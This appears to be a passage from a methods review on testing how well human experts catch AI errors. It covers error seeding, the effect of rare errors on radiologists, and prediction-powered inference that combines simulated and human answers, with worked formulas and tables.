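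A simulation can lead researchers to discard a good explanation because the simulated expert is badly designed, already has the answer, or lacks knowledge that real experts have. Researchers would therefore be safer discarding an explanation only when it does clearly worse than the others in several different simulations. They could also add one randomly chosen rejected explanation to each study with real experts. Over many studies, the results for these explanations would show how often screening rejects good ones.

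Under the protocol in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026), researchers abandon a surrogate if the bias in its estimated effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, or if its answers are more than ten times as variable as people's. If a smaller bias could cancel half of the effect, the study needs four times as many simulated answers, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the remaining effect. Estimating the bias takes human answers, so even screening requires a small pilot study with people.

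### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Whichever participants researchers choose, they see faults that somebody decided to plant. Software testers have dealt with this problem since the 1970s. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a technique by Mills called error seeding. One tester plants faults in a program and another looks for faults. The share of planted faults that the second tester finds serves as an estimate of the share of natural faults found:

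natural faults in total ≈ natural faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found).

Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted faults and 9 natural ones. The estimated total is 9 × 20/15 = 12 natural faults, which leaves three still hidden. This estimate is right only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The table shows how the estimate from the same nine discoveries changes if natural faults are easier or harder to find.

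| Chance of finding a natural fault | Natural faults in total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 75% (same as planted) | 12 | 3 |
| 50% | 18 | 9 |
| 25% | 36 | 27 |

The reviewers' results are the same in every row, so we can't tell from them which row is correct. Chance alone could also put the estimate anywhere from 10 to 18, because finding 15 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate from about 51% to 91%.

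A related formula in *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If reviewers find all S planted faults and no natural ones, the formula gives a confidence of S/(S + 1) that there are no natural faults, which is 95% for 19 planted faults. A hospital could reach 95% if its reviewers found 19 conspicuous tags pasted into X-rays and no natural faults, but this would tell it nothing about subtler faults.

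According to Aurigemma and Panko, people who plant faults tend to choose simple ones and overlook some kinds that occur naturally. In practice, error seeding has given good estimates for faults that are easy to find but poor ones for faults that are hard to find. Their own experiment used errors that students had made while building spreadsheets. Other students found these natural errors about as often as people in earlier studies had found planted ones. But two spreadsheet-checking programs were almost useless, even though the students who graded their warnings were told to give the programs the benefit of the doubt. In an earlier study by Nixon and O'Hara, other programs caught up to 84% of 17 planted errors.

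Tests with planted errors estimated fairly accurately how well people catch natural errors, but they seem to have greatly overestimated how well programs do. This evidence is only suggestive, because the studies used different programs and spreadsheets. Simulated experts are also programs, so one that catches the same planted errors as radiologists may still miss natural errors that radiologists would catch.

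The choice of planted errors can determine whether people or programs do better. In a study by Anderson that Aurigemma and Panko also describe, 65 people found an average of 37% of 15 planted spreadsheet errors, compared with 27% for 11 checking programs. On the four errors that most favoured the programs, such as a number stored as text, the programs averaged 57% and people 24%. On the other 11 errors, people averaged 41% and the programs 16%.

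Some software researchers are more optimistic. In mutation testing, they make many copies of a program, each with one small fault added, and count how many of these faults go undetected. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that this count tracks the number of remaining natural faults closely enough for ranking. That would be enough to compare explanations, because researchers only need the explanation that exposes more planted faults to expose more natural ones too. However, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that mutation testing assumes that the program is nearly correct and that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones. Both assumptions are doubtful for image classifiers.

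Researchers can reduce the problem by basing planted faults on a catalogue of natural ones that records how common and how visible each kind is. They can also report a separate catch rate for each kind of fault. Alternatively, they can collect cases where the model made a natural error and the correct answer has since become known, and plant those among ordinary cases.

### Rare errors

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with real cancers and 50 without cancer into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

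| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% cancer | 30% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancer | 12% | 27% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

Seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The d′ and c values, calculated from the overall rates, suggest that radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. They may also have been less sensitive, but that difference could be due to chance. The settings differed in other ways too. For example, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that no patient depended on them.

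Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of target rarity. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites one in which people found about 93% of targets when half of the displays contained a target, and 70% when 1% did. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy.

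In the study by Kayser and colleagues, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. If a hospital's AI is wrong far less often, doctors there will probably miss a larger share of its errors than the participants did. Some of the doctors' reluctance to object would be reasonable, because fewer of their objections would be justified. Suppose a doctor catches 70% of errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound suggestions. Three in four of her objections are justified when 30% of suggestions are wrong, but only about one in 15 when 1% are wrong.

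When errors are rarer than in the study, the benefit of an explanation may change less than the catch rate. In the earlier invented study, people caught 50% of errors without an explanation and 70% with explanation B. If rarity raised everyone's threshold by 0.5 and left their sensitivity unchanged, they would catch 31% and 51%, so B would still add 20 points. But people might stop looking at an explanation that almost never reveals anything, and then B would add nothing.

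Testing people at a realistic error rate takes a lot of time. Researchers need 2,000 cases to show each doctor 20 errors at a rate of 1%. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study took 36 seconds per X-ray without an explanation, and at that pace 2,000 cases would take each doctor 20 hours. Spreading the cases over months of ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did, avoids this but requires the hospital's cooperation.

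Simulated experts can't replace real ones in testing whether people become less alert when errors are rare. A simulated expert that follows a fixed rule applies it the same way throughout, and one that sees each case in isolation has no information about how rare errors have been. A trained agent can adjust its threshold to the error rate in its training data, but this doesn't reproduce the effect of boredom on a person's attention.

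Making errors more common for a while is also an imperfect remedy for real experts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

When researchers can recruit only 50 experts, adding 5,000 simulated answers and analysing them all together can give precise but wrong results. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a language model labelled data with 90% accuracy. Treating its labels as human ones biased the result by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

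Prediction-powered inference avoids this by using the simulated answers only to adjust the human average. Suppose 50 experts each judge one randomly chosen case with a planted error, and 30 of them (60%) catch it. A simulated expert judges the same 50 cases and catches 80%. It then judges 5,000 more cases from the same source and catches 74%. The 50 cases were evidently easier than average for the simulation, so they were probably somewhat easier for the experts too. The method therefore lowers the human figure:

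estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the large pool − simulated average on the human cases).

With a weight λ of 0.6, the estimate is 60% + 0.6 × (74% − 80%) = 56.4%. The simulated expert tends to catch too many errors, but this doesn't bias the estimate because it affects both simulated averages and cancels out.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation ρ between human and simulated answers to the same cases. If human answers have standard deviation σ_Y and simulated ones σ_f, and the pool is so large that its average is practically exact, the variance of the estimate from n human answers is

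(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n.

The best weight is λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, which gives

σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) / n.

Human answers alone give a variance of σ_Y²/n, so the simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) also gives the factor for a limited pool of N simulated answers, 1 − ρ²N/(n + N). The table shows how many experts would give the same precision without a simulation.

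| Correlation ρ | 50 experts and 200 simulated answers | 50 experts and unlimited simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 139 |

Matching experts' average catch rate therefore does little by itself to reduce the number of experts a study needs. Suppose experts catch 60% of planted errors, and one simulated expert also catches 60%, but its catches are unrelated to theirs. Then ρ is 0, and adding it to a study of 50 experts makes the estimate no more precise. Another simulated expert catches 80%, including every error that the experts catch. Its average is 20 points too high, but ρ is about 0.61, so adding it makes the estimate from 50 experts as precise as one from 80 experts alone.

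The simulated fraud analysts in the study by Martin and colleagues resembled the real ones on average, but much less on individual orders. With TreeInterpreter explanations, the agreement between simulated and real analysts on individual orders corresponds very roughly to a correlation of 0.3. At that correlation, 50 real answers supplemented with simulated ones would give about the same precision as 55 real answers alone. Researchers could have got about the same gain by using the fraud model's score instead of simulated answers.

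Comparing two explanations is harder still. If each expert works with and without a heat map, the relevant correlation is between the human and simulated differences across the two conditions. A simulated radiologist's results may correlate well with real radiologists' results in each condition because the same X-rays are difficult for both, yet fail to predict which X-rays the heat map helps with. The simulation would then add almost nothing to the comparison.

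*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to experiments that combine people and language models. The gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas gave the equivalent of at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%, which would make 50 experts equivalent to 57.

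Most of the budget should go to people even when the simulation is good. In an example with invented data, van Loon and Kanopka divide $5,000 between human answers and fairly accurate predictions. The best plan pays for 970 people instead of 1,000 and spends the remaining $150 on predictions. It is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people.

With few experts, researchers have to estimate the best weight from a small number of human answers, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that errors in this estimate can outweigh the benefit when the correlation is low. The experts' cases must also come from the same population as the simulated ones. If the experts saw only pasted tags, researchers can't use their answers to correct the simulation's mistakes about natural faults. Hullman and colleagues also point out that by the time researchers have enough human answers to estimate the simulation's bias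 reliably, they may have enough for the whole study.
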